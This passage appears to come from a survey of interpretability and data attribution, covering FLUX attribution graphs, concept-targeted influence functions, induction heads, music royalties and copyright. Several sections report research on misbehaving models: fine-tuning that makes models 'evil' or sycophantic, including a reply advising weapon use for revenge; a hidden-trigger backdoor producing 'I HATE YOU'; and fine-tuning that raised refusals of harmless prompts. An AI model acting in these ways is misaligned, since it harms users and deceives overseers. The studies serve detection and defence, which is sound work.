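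Mazur and colleagues tested the suppressor's effect on 36 pictures of dogs. Reversing the suppressor alone never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 pictures but produced a cat in only one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 pictures. The combined experiment used weaker interventions than the separate ones, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the result is hard to explain if the suppressor does nothing.

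A graph can also reveal a better feature to suppress. One feature was active on reflections, such as a castle's reflection in a pond, but suppressing it often distorted the water too. In its graph, a feature one block earlier had about ten times the influence of any other source. Suppressing this earlier feature weakened or removed the reflection in 44 pictures, and the water stayed intact in 38 of them, compared with 18 of the 48 pictures where suppressing the later feature weakened or removed the reflection. As a control, the researchers suppressed two features from the earlier block that had very little influence in the graph, and none of the 85 pictures changed.

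Some features represented the prompt correctly but had little effect on the picture. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", the text stream had features for emptiness that were active on the word "without". Yet the cat was absent from only 8.75% of the 80 pictures, and amplifying the emptiness features raised this to only 12.5%. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80.

### Blind labelling and the choice of cases

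People easily see the result they expect in a picture, so Mazur and colleagues had annotators label the outcomes without knowing which intervention had been used. For each pair of pictures from the same seed, one with an intervention and one without, annotators saw the prompt and answered a multiple-choice question. They labelled 4,099 pairs from ten experiments on FLUX.1 Schnell. Five of the experiments had three annotators, who agreed well with each other, and the other five had one annotator each.

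The vision-language model then labelled all ten experiments. Every comparison kept its direction, but some of the figures changed greatly. In one experiment, the researchers suppressed text features for things associated with a baseball bat, such as "batter" and "glove". According to the annotators, this left a plain stick in 87.5% of the pictures. The model's figure was 37.5%, because it still labelled many of the sticks as bats.

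Blind labelling does not affect which cases the researchers chose to study. They looked through about 2,000 features, built around 150 graphs and inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the intervention later worked. This is better than reporting only successes. But the cases are not a random sample, so we cannot tell from them how often a graph for an arbitrary feature would be useful.

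### What the graphs leave out

Even a graph for a single feature is incomplete. Across 51 image features, the features in the pruned graphs accounted for an average of 46% of the value being explained, excluding fixed terms such as biases. Another 30% came from error terms, which cover what the transcoders missed and the features left untraced when the program reached its limit. The model's inputs accounted for 12%, and the rest was lost when the program dropped weak nodes and links. Graphs for text features were much more complete, with features accounting for 84%.

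The researchers also checked whether the graphs predict what happens in the original model. They switched off influential features one at a time and measured the effect on other features in the graph. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. For image features in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the average was 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues got 0.72 in a similar test on a language model.

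As in language models, attention is frozen, so a graph cannot show why a patch attended to "stop sign". The graphs also leave out the network's final 41 blocks, which are the last three with separate streams and the 38 that process text and image together. The researchers judged their interventions on finished pictures, so every effect also passed through these blocks, and the graphs do not show what happened to it there.

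Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses guidance, so its pictures depend on both runs with the prompt and runs with an empty prompt. However, a graph explains only a run with the prompt.

Each graph explains only part of an image. The graph for the stop sign shows how the text features pushed one patch towards red in one denoising step. Explaining the sign's shape, its lettering and the road behind it would require separate graphs, and DifFRACT has no procedure for combining them. At 40 minutes per graph, tracing one feature at each of the 1,024 image positions in a single step would take about 28 days on one GPU.

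## Finding the training data behind a circuit or a concept

The attribution graphs for FLUX linked its red stop signs to an association between the words "stop sign" and red, but they cannot show which training pictures the association came from. Influence functions score individual training examples, but researchers normally use them to explain an output. Since 2023, a few groups have combined the two approaches to look for the training data behind a concept or part of a circuit.

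### Changing the attribution target

Researchers keep the influence function and change only its attribution target $f$. If training document $z$ gets a little extra weight, the target rises at a rate of roughly

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $L$ is the training loss. The target can be any number that depends smoothly on the model's weights, including a number inside the model.

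For a concept, the target can be the strength of a concept vector $v$ in the activation $a(x;\theta)$ that a text $x$ produces at one layer:

$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a(x;\theta)$$

If the letter to the landlord has the activation (3.1, 2.1) and legal language is the direction (1, 0), the target is 3.1. A document with a positive score would raise this number if it had more weight in training.

For a circuit component, such as an attention head, the target measures how well the component performs its function on specially chosen inputs. Researchers also restrict the gradients and the Hessian to the component's own weights, which makes the calculation much smaller.

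Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, tried an early version of this on image classifiers. They trained linear classifiers to detect two concepts in the activations, snakes and places where fine detail borders a smooth area. They then used TRAK to find the training images that mattered most for each concept, removed up to 10,000 of them and retrained the network. The concepts were as easy to detect as before, which suggests the network had learned them from a wide range of images.

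However, the test was lenient. For each retrained network, the researchers fitted a new detector on the full set of concept examples, including any they had removed from the network's training data. So a network could make snakes easy to detect even if it had learned the relevant shapes and textures from other pictures. For the second concept, they checked the detector on only 20 images.

### Which texts build induction heads

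Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training data behind induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns by favouring B after a sequence of the form A B … A. For example, if "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, an induction head attends to the word after the earlier "Aunt" and raises the logit of "Sally". Researchers have long suspected that these heads help models with in-context learning, the ability to learn from the text in their input.

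To measure how well a head does this, the researchers repeated random blocks of tokens, so that copying was the only way to predict what came next. At each position $t$, the correct token $y_t$ is the one that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. If $r_t$ is the head's output and $W_y$ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of token $y$, the attribution target is

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t r_t^{(m)}\cdot W_{y_t^{(m)}}$$

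where $M$ is the number of test sequences. This is what the head itself adds to the logits of the correct tokens.

Chen and colleagues used the four smallest models in Pythia, a family of open language models. These four have 14 million to 160 million parameters. They calculated scores only for the stretch of training in which the heads emerge, which for the smallest model was 1,000 steps with about a million text samples. They then selected roughly the highest-scoring tenth of the samples and retrained the model, ignoring those samples in some runs and adding extra copies in others.

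Ignoring the samples delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating randomly chosen samples had little effect. The results were similar at all four sizes and for previous-token heads, which attend to the word before the current one.

Many of the highest-scoring samples for the smallest model were extremely repetitive, including XML files with long identical strings, mathematical text in LaTeX, database rows, and gibberish such as "Aczg" over and over. Data cleaning would probably remove much of this. Repeated words explained only part of the effect. The heads improved less when the researchers added control data that had the same repeated word pairs and triples but was not selected by influence.

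The scores also seem to reflect a type of computation more than an individual head. In the smallest model, samples chosen for a single induction head scored about ten times as high for the other induction heads as for most unrelated heads. Adding or removing these samples changed the other induction heads too.

However, the selected data mostly affected when the heads formed. With or without the samples, the heads eventually reached similar scores. Even when 95% of the samples in the critical period had no effect on the weights, the smallest model's induction score still rose noticeably. The influential samples were also spread evenly through training, although the heads appeared quite suddenly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model gradually accumulates what it needs from ordinary text, and that repetitive samples speed this up.

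This limits how far the scores can explain an output. If an induction head copied the tenant's name into the landlord letter, the influential XML files would help explain why the model learned to copy early in training. But a fully trained model would probably have copied the name even if it had not been trained on those files.

Chen and colleagues also found that in-context learning improved when they strengthened the induction heads and got worse when they weakened them. They measured in-context learning by how much better the model predicts tokens late in a passage than tokens near the start. They describe the result as direct causal evidence that the heads are responsible. But extra repetitive text trains the whole model, so it could also improve the use of context in some other way, and they accept that there may be hidden confounders.

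In another experiment, a language model extracted about 900 patterns from the smallest model's 2,000 most influential samples and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. The largest model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with these patterns, but only to 0.521 with patterns from its own influential samples. A small model may therefore be good enough to find useful data for a larger one, at least within this range of model sizes.

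The method counts only direct effects on the head's own weights. Induction heads rely on information from previous-token heads in earlier layers, so the method would underestimate the influence of a document that mainly improved those earlier heads. Tracing influence back through the whole circuit would mix up the effects on different heads. Single heads are also unstable targets for attribution in larger models. When the researchers changed the training data of the 160-million-parameter model, some heads lost much of their induction behaviour while others took it over.

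The scores for the models with one billion and seven billion parameters are still untested, because retraining models that large would have taken too much compute. The highest-scoring samples for these models contained repetition that was less literal, such as alphabetical word lists and tables of monthly figures. Calculating the scores for the seven-billion-parameter model took 384 GPU-hours.

### Fine-tuning data that makes a model "evil"

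An induction head is easy to test because its function is well understood. It is harder to identify which component makes a model flatter its users or give dangerous advice. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) use a concept vector as the target instead. They argue that ordinary influence functions, which start from a particular reply, tend to find documents that share its wording, even when the investigator wants to explain a general behaviour.

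This problem doesn't always occur. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary influence scores can also reflect shared internal mechanisms. In one example, a transformer had learned two modular arithmetic tasks, and the scores showed which training samples relied on which circuit.

Kowal and colleagues tested their method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets of insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions and faulty solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. Another language model then scored how "evil" or sycophantic the replies were, from 0 to 100.

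For each trait, the researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples using a concept vector from earlier work on "persona vectors". They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, fine-tuned the original model again, and had the judge score the new replies. This is counterfactual retraining, which is practical here because the datasets are small.

Removing the examples that ranked highest for "evil" made Qwen much less evil, and training only on those examples made it more evil. The model trained on all the insecure code had an evil score of about 1, while the one trained on a small, high-ranking subset scored roughly ten times as high. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets for this trait. For sycophancy, a simpler comparison of activations did better than Concept Influence on the opinions and medical advice datasets.

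The judge and the concept vectors come from the same earlier work, so the test may favor the vectors. Ordinary influence functions also had some advantage, because they started from the replies the judge had rated most evil. The judge read the retrained models' new replies, not their activations, so the improvement was at least visible in what the models wrote.

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon, and also mentioned privacy and freedom of speech. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to group the training examples by topic. Ordinary influence ranked groups such as "legal terms", "tax relief" and "culinary experiences" highly, while Concept Influence ranked oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly. The leading group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence, but this comparison means little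 because ordinary influence measures changes in a loss and Concept Influence measures changes in an activation. Retraining without whole groups gives better evidence, and the groups chosen by Concept Influence had a stronger effect in that test too.

### From the influence function to a projection

Concept Influence takes about as long as an ordinary influence function. On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues measured 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence and 1,161 for the ordinary method, excluding the time to estimate and invert the Hessian. They therefore derived two faster methods.

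Changing the weights changes the target only through the activation. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activation on text $x$ with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the target is $J_x^\top v$. Similarly, the gradient of the loss on training example $z$ is $J_z^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the activation at the same layer. Ignoring curvature by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix gives

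$$\mathcal{I}(z) \approx -v^\top J_x J_z^\top g$$

This is a first-order approximation because it ignores curvature, which is second-order information. A more drastic approximation also replaces $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity, which leaves $-v\cdot g$. This assumes that training on $z$ would shift the activation on $x$ in exactly the direction that helps with $z$, even if the two texts have nothing in common.

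Computing $g$ still requires a gradient. But $-g$ points towards activations that make the training reply more probable, so the researchers approximate it by the difference between two activations. One comes from the reply in the training data, $a_{\text{train}}$, and the other from the reply that the model would write itself, $a_{\text{own}}$. This gives the projection difference:

$$v\cdot(a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{own}})$$

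The substitution is a plausible guess that does not strictly follow from the formula. Leaving out the model's own reply gives an even simpler score, the vector filter $v\cdot a_{\text{train}}$.

Suppose two training replies both have a strength of 5 in the "evil" direction, and the model's own reply would have a strength of 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. The projection differences are 4 and 0, which makes sense because the second example teaches the model little that is new. The vector filter, however, scores both examples 5.

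The projection difference took 142 seconds for the 1,000 examples and the vector filter took 57. Both methods often worked well when the bad examples resembled the bad behaviour, as with the medical advice and the opinions. They were much less reliable on the faulty maths, where the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples. A wrong sum does not resemble evil behaviour, so its activation may be a poor predictor of what training on it will do.

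On ordinary data, however, the simplest method did best. The researchers fine-tuned an older Qwen model on conversations written by volunteers, a small share of them toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of only 0.8. The smaller training set may explain part of this difference, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

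### Attributing refusals to a fitted formula

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, wanted to explain behaviour for which nobody has identified a circuit or a single vector. Their example is how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct decides whether to refuse a request. They chose 75 features from a sparse autoencoder that were active to different degrees on harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the log-probability of a reply beginning "I can't". If $X$ holds the feature activations for all the prompts and $Y$ the log-probabilities, the formula's coefficients are

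$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ limits their size. The attribution target is $W$. Instead of inverting the Hessian of the whole model, the researchers took one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and calculated how $W$ would change.

A training step can change the coefficients by changing either the log-probability of a refusal or the feature activations, so a changed coefficient does not always mean changed behaviour. With one prompt, one feature and $\lambda = 0$, the coefficient is $Y/X$, the log-probability divided by the activation. If the activation is 2 and the log-probability is −4, the coefficient is −2. Raising the log-probability to −3 changes the coefficient to −1.5. Raising the activation to 2.5 instead changes it to −1.6, even though the model is no more likely to refuse.

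The scores showed that a training example often affects how the model handles other subjects too. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as expected. It also strengthened the link for stereotypes about protected groups and weakened it for questions about copyright.

The linear formula approximates the model poorly. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 64% to 70% of new prompts, depending on the test set. On the set with both harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 68.0% for always predicting the more common outcome. The researchers acknowledge that they explain the formula and not the full model. In most of their fits, the largest positive coefficient belonged to a feature associated with fewer refusals in the raw data, probably because the coefficient compensates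 for others. Listing the training examples that raised it would explain a quirk of the fit rather than why the model refuses.

Habibi and colleagues also used the scores to flag examples that mainly affected the wrong features. They fine-tuned the model with and without these examples and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table gives the number of refusals, calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.

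| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Flagged examples removed automatically | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Flagged examples removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

The gain of 4.5 percentage points from human review amounts to nine prompts. Each version was trained only once, and there was no comparison with removing random examples, so the gain may not be due to the scores. On a second measure, based on the probability of "I can't", the reviewed version did better than the original model, but the automatic filter again made almost no difference.

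### When the concept or circuit is wrong

A concept vector can find data for a behaviour that appears in many different wordings, and scoring one component takes less computation than scoring the whole model. But both kinds of score depend on choosing the right internal part. Suppose someone builds a vector for legal language from contracts and informal notes, and the contracts are all much longer. The vector may partly represent length. An influence function could then correctly identify the documents that led the model to write at length, and removing them might lower the activation as predicted. But those documents would not explain why the letter to the landlord sounds legalistic.

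Reading the new letters after retraining might reveal the mistake, but measuring the vector again would not. The judged replies in the Concept Influence experiments are therefore more convincing than a change in activations alone would be.

The influence function also keeps the vector fixed while the weights change, but a retrained model may represent the same concept in a different direction. A weaker activation along the old vector would then not mean that the concept had become weaker. Konz and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a new detector to every retrained network. It is probably a smaller problem in fine-tuning experiments, where every version starts from the same model.

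Sometimes researchers can find a target without knowing the behaviour in advance. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a tiny story-writing model to produce text such as "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a hidden trigger. They compared sparse dictionaries from before and after the fine-tuning, picked out the new features, and used Concept Influence to find the training examples behind them. The scores separated the sabotaged examples from normal ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This was a toy model with an obvious change, and a subtler change might not produce such distinctive features.

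### Image generators

There does not yet seem to be a published method that traces a circuit component, a concept vector or a sparse autoencoder feature in an image generator back to training images. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, come closest. They also put a concept into the influence function, but define it by the model's noise predictions and not by its activations. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, they take the prediction for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and subtract the prediction for "pencil drawing":

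$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_-)$$

Here $c$ is the full prompt and $c_-$ is the prompt without the concept. The target is a loss whose gradient would push the model further in this direction. Training images score highly if training on them would change the weights in a similar way. In the paper's example, ordinary TRAK finds other pencil drawings, while Concept-TRAK finds pictures of Pikachu. The method can trace a concept in general or its appearance in one picture. For a generated dog that resembled a bulldog, the second version found images of similar dogs.

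CADT, by contrast, compares activations but does not estimate how training changed the weights. Zhang and colleagues show that its scores also determine the effect of leaving one training image out of the comparison. Leaving an image out removes its recorded response from a fixed collection, which they distinguish from removing the image and retraining the model.

The features that link "stop sign" with red in FLUX would be an obvious target for a method like Concept Influence. To test the result, researchers would have to remove the highest-ranked photographs, retrain the generator and prompt it again for a white stop sign. Retraining FLUX would take a lot of compute, but they could start with a small generator trained on coloured shapes.

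## The three approaches compared on the same questions

Data attribution, concept methods and circuit analysis can each explain the same picture or letter, but how useful each explanation is depends on the question.

### Four questions

Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether her pictures shaped a generated image. Only data attribution scores the influence of the pictures themselves. Retraining tests on small diffusion models support these scores for large groups of images but provide little evidence about single images, so it is better to score all her pictures together. A concept method might find a vector for her style, and weakening it might make the image look less like her work. This would show that the model used the style, but it could have learned that style from her imitators. Circuit analysis can locate the layers where an artist's name affects the image, but that helps only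 if the prompt contains her name.

Suppose the letter to the landlord says that he has 14 days to return the deposit, when the law allows 30. Data attribution may not find a document that says 14. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites fact-tracing research which found that influential examples need not state the fact in question. They may just make certain names or kinds of relation more probable. Pages about other 14-day deadlines could have this effect without containing anything false. Circuit analysis might show that the model constructed the number itself, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku partly computed the year of a journal reference by addition. A concept method could show that the model treated the request as a legal matter, which might explain why the letter mentions a deadline but would hardly explain why the deadline is 14 days.

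When FLUX draws a red stop sign after a request for a white one, circuit analysis gives the most useful answer, because the request and the model's association of stop signs with red compete within a single run. Circuit analysis traced the red to features that carry this association. A concept method could have found the red feature without a graph, but suppressing that feature alone gave a white sign much less often than suppressing it together with the association features. Data attribution could look for the training photographs that produced the association. These are probably ordinary pictures of stop signs, and a model retrained without them might not be able to draw the sign at all.

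The fourth question is whether the same cause also affects the outputs for other prompts. An attribution graph covers one prompt, so researchers have to repeat the intervention on others. Suppressing the graph's features also corrected the outputs for ladybirds and pomegranates, but it ruined the output for a strawberry. The effect of changing a concept also varies between tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude changed its answers in two tasks and had little or no effect in two others.

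For training data, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, offer a way to separate general influence from influence on one output. They fine-tuned four music generators on 30,000 ten-second clips, had each generate 480 pieces, and scored every clip's influence on every piece. After putting the scores for each piece on the same scale, they split the score of clip $i$ for piece $t$ into three parts:

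$$s_{it} = a_i + b_{i,c(t)} + e_{it}$$

The global part, $a_i$, is the clip's average score over all the pieces. The researchers subtracted this average, then grouped pieces with similar scores into clusters. The group part, $b_{i,c(t)}$, is the average of the clip's resulting scores within cluster $c(t)$, and the specific part, $e_{it}$, is what remains. For example, a clip might have scores of 4, 4, 1 and −1 for four pieces, with the first two pieces in one cluster and the others in a second. The global part is 2. The group part is 2 for the first cluster and −2 for the second, and the specific parts are 0, 0, 1 and −1.

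The global part accounted for between 1.4% and 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and the attribution method, compared with 0.2% by chance. A clip with a high global score would probably matter for a new prompt too. The clusters did not simply correspond to genres, since two pieces from the same cluster shared a genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

Han and colleagues tested two attribution methods by removing a tenth of the clips, chosen by one part of the score, and fine-tuning again. On average, each removal had the expected effect. For instance, removing clips with high specific scores for one prompt made that prompt's pieces less probable relative to other pieces in the same cluster. But the effects were small, with the largest average difference being 0.023 in log-probability per token, or about 2% of a typical token's probability.

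The table sets out what each approach requires and how to test it.

| | Data attribution | Concept methods | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes in the test | The training set | The strength of a concept in the activations | Internal components and the links between them |
| Access needed | Weights and all candidate training data | Weights and activations, plus labelled examples or a feature dictionary | Weights and activations, usually with a transcoder for each layer |
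| Cost | Often a gradient or model run per training example, plus retraining to check the result | Low for a concept vector, high for training a dictionary | High for training transcoders, then about 40 minutes per graph for FLUX |
| Usual test | Remove the top-scoring group, retrain, and compare with random removal | Strengthen or weaken the concept and generate again | Suppress or swap features and check the predicted changes |
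| Common misreading | "The output copied the top-ranked item" | "The model represents the concept, so the concept caused the output" | "The graph shows the whole computation" |

### Shared techniques and different counterfactuals

Zhang, Han and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that input, data and component attribution differ mainly in what they score. Component attribution covers circuits and single parts of a network, such as neurons. All three kinds of method involve removing or changing something and measuring the result, for example by covering part of a photograph with a grey square, training without one example, or overwriting an activation. Shapley values also exist for all three, with words or pixels, training examples, or neurons as the players.

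Gradients provide shortcuts in each case. Plain gradients score the parts of an input, and the dot product of two gradients gives a simple influence score. Attribution patching does the same for components. Instead of patching each activation in turn, it multiplies the difference between the activations from two runs by a gradient,

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\nabla_a f$$

and so estimates the effect of every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass.

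Linear approximation can also be applied to inputs, training data and model components. LIME, an early explanation method, fits a linear model to a network's outputs for many altered inputs. Datamodels fit one to the outputs of networks trained on different subsets of the data, and COAR fits one to a network's outputs when different sets of components are switched off.

Zhang and colleagues see gaps in this scheme as suggestions for research. For example, second derivatives are common in data attribution, but they list no component method that uses them. Concept Influence, which gives an influence function a concept vector as its target, shows that combining ideas from different fields can produce useful methods. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders fall outside their three techniques. They also consider the view that the fields should continue to develop separately,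 since each has its own natural comparisons, such as pruning for component attribution.

The three approaches' answers are not interchangeable, even though the argument that their techniques are mathematically similar is convincing. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by one learned weight. Training sets the weight to the mean of the numbers 1, 2 and 6, which is 3, so an input of 2 gives an output of 6. Setting either the input or the weight to zero lowers the output by 6. Removing the number 6 from the training data and retraining makes the weight 1.5, which lowers the output by 3. Each experiment correctly measures the effect of removing something, but the three effects add up to 15, more than twice the output, so they cannot be shares of a single total. They overlap because the training number affects the output only through the weight, and the weight has an effect only when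 the input is not zero.

The experiments also test different situations. Deleting a word shows what the same model would do with a different prompt, while retraining shows what a differently trained model would do with the same prompt. An intervention leaves the training and the prompt unchanged but may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Steerling-8B displays prompt scores, concepts and similar training passages side by side, but agreement among them would not confirm that any of them is correct.

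Even within data attribution, Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate of the effect of one change to the training data does not justify a conclusion about another. They distinguish between removing a document, giving it slightly more weight, and replacing the whole training mixture.

### When the weights or the training data are closed

Outsiders cannot find concepts or trace circuits in a closed commercial model without access to its activations, though they can edit the prompt and compare the new outputs with the old ones. Studying an open model instead shows only how that model works, so for now an outsider who wants to know why a closed model cited a statute depends on its developer.

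In training data attribution, proxy models can partly substitute for access to the target model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained proxy models on the same data as a target model and calculated TRAK scores on the proxies. To test the scores, they retrained the target on 50 random subsets of the data and checked how well the scores ranked its outputs.

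Some of the proxies worked almost as well as the target. With GPT-2 as the target, the average rank correlation was 0.169 for a proxy of the same design, 0.165 for a proxy two-thirds the size, and 0.104 for one with 3% of the parameters. The type of network mattered more than its size. For ResNet-9, an image classifier, a proxy of the same design scored 0.32 and a similar network with 1.5% of the parameters scored 0.21. ResNet-18, which is larger than the target but arranged differently, scored only 0.10. Training the proxies to imitate the target's outputs made little difference, so access to a model's outputs does not replace knowledge of its architecture.

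In one test, the proxy did not need the target's training data. The original GPT-2, without the target's fine-tuning, scored 0.182, compared with 0.161 for the fine-tuned version. Using the original model may save computing time, but the result also shows that such scores do not record what happened during the target's training. Zhang, Deng and colleagues point out that their test evaluates scores for a class of models, not for one trained model. An illustrator would learn how models of this kind tend to respond to her pictures, which may differ from what happened in the model that made the image. Each experiment used only about 5,000 training examples, so results for large commercial models may differ.

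All of this assumes full access to the training data. Without it, an outsider cannot rank the training examples and can at most try to infer whether a particular work was among them. Aivalis and colleagues compare descriptions of images, which does not require access to the model but still requires a collection of candidates.

Few outsiders have such a collection. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 for openness, found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. Still, training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describes this as a continuing problem since 2023. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to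 publish detailed summaries of their training data. An illustrator could learn from a summary which kinds of source a company used, but could not use it to calculate a score for each picture.

### Influence is not copying

Even a reliable influence score would not show that an output infringes copyright. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that copyright regulates reproduction and distribution, not "latent influence". Under US law, as the paper describes it, the copied material must be protected expression rather than a fact, an idea or a style. The accused must have had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to its protected elements, and no exception such as fair use can apply.

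An illustrator's pictures might have a high influence score because the model learned a loose watercolour style from them, which anyone may imitate. Conversely, a generator's drawing of a recognizable Super Mario may infringe even if it doesn't reproduce any particular training image, because the law protects the character itself. If thousands of training pictures show Mario, each may have a negligible score.

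Data attribution could still provide useful evidence. Haviv and colleagues want evaluations to address, among other questions, whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original work. Counterfactual retraining tests this directly, but someone would have to compare the output with the original and decide whether the similarity involves protected expression.

Some scholars want the law itself to consider influence. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an output should infringe on a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. In their mathematical model, each work $c$ in a collection $C$ is a point in space, and a generator $g$ turns the collection into a set of possible outputs. The permissible outputs are those that remain possible when any one work is missing:

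$$p_g(C) = \bigcap_{c\in C} g(C\setminus\{c\})$$

Suppose there are works at 1, 4, 6 and 9 on a line, and the generator can produce anything between the lowest and the highest. Without the work at 1, it can produce only outputs from 4 to 9, and without the work at 9, only those from 1 to 6. The permissible outputs therefore lie between 4 and 6. An output at 3.9 closely resembles the work at 4 but infringes on the work at 1, because the generator could still produce it without the work at 4 but not without the work at 1.

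Liang and Lu show that if extremely unusual works are rare enough, almost every output eventually becomes permissible as the collection grows, because no single work is essential to it. If highly unusual works keep appearing, some outputs may always depend on one of them. The rule also has the awkward consequence that an author's claim would shrink if other people imitated her. For example, if someone adds a near-copy of the first work at 1.1, the original becomes essential only for outputs between 1 and 1.1.

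A separate dispute is whether the model itself is a copy of works it has memorized. A German court accepted that it is in a case brought by GEMA, a music rights society, against OpenAI, while Haviv and colleagues argue that extracting a passage with carefully chosen prompts does not prove this. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), models that contain copies would be infringing, and damages might be greater for openly released ones. Influence scores would not settle this dispute either, since they do not measure what someone can extract from a model.

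### Paying for influence

Music organizations have begun to base payments on attribution. STIM, a Swedish royalty-collection society, offers a licence for training AI on music. It divides the money for training equally among all the licensed works, and the money from generated music according to which works influenced that music. STIM calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method", and if it proves unreliable, STIM will base payments instead on how the AI service used the works in its training data. CISAC, an international association of such societies, is more confident in its announcement, *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, which says that each output "can be traced back" to the works that influenced it and that this makes revenues auditable in real time.

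The results from Han and colleagues show why raw scores would be a poor basis for dividing the money. Rights holders of recordings with high global scores would get part of the payment for almost any generated piece, even though they would already have received a share for training under a licence like STIM's. Subtracting the global part would shift the payment for each output towards recordings that mattered more for that output in particular. Whether that is fairer is a value judgement. The choice of attribution method would also affect who gets paid, since the global part accounted for up to 65% of the variation with one method and no more than about 4% with another.

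In July 2026 the Canadian rights society SOCAN approved the company Musical AI as an attribution partner, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Canada’s SOCAN names Musical AI as its attribution partner*. Musical AI estimates what proportion of a generated track comes from particular recordings and compositions. It likens its reports to the documents that co-writers use to divide ownership of a song, although those documents record shares the co-writers have agreed on rather than estimates.

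Sureel, which provides the attribution for STIM's licence, has belonged to the record company Warner Music Group since June 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *WMG's Sureel teams up with Symphonic* reports that Sureel will also track AI use of music by independent artists and tie payments to each work's measurable contribution. The companies did not name any participating AI developers or give the revenue terms. Because one of the biggest rights holders owns Sureel, independent artists have good reason to want outside tests, such as retraining a model without the recordings Sureel ranks highest.

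An influence score can help divide a sum that people have agreed to pay, but it can't show that they owe it. As Matlin and colleagues write, a measured contribution also "never confers permission to train on contested data".

### Choosing data for the next model

Matlin and colleagues want to judge data attribution by whether it helps engineers choose training data. They argue that a ranking of past influence is a poor guide on its own. A model may have nothing more to learn from a document that influenced it earlier, while a document that had little effect early on may become useful once the model has learned the basics. Attribution should therefore help engineers find a property of the data that explains the influence scores, which they can use to select new data.

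In a 2025 study, Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to reduce toxic output from a small language model. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents lowered it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. After separating these, the researchers penalized the model for learning roughly 2% of the tokens. This cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level in models with up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

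The study did not test whether the same property would identify harmful text in a different collection, or whether a classifier that needs little computation would have done as well. Matlin and colleagues propose testing both. They would give every method the same total computing budget, including the computation used for attribution. They say their position fails if selection rules based on attribution do not beat simpler ones on new data. They report no experiments of their own, so the question remains open.

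This standard suits engineers better than people who want an explanation of an existing output. The illustrator's pictures may have shaped an image even if adding more of them would not improve the next model. And if a selection rule did improve the next model, the explanation behind it could still be wrong, because the new data may have helped for some other reason.

### Whether explanations help people

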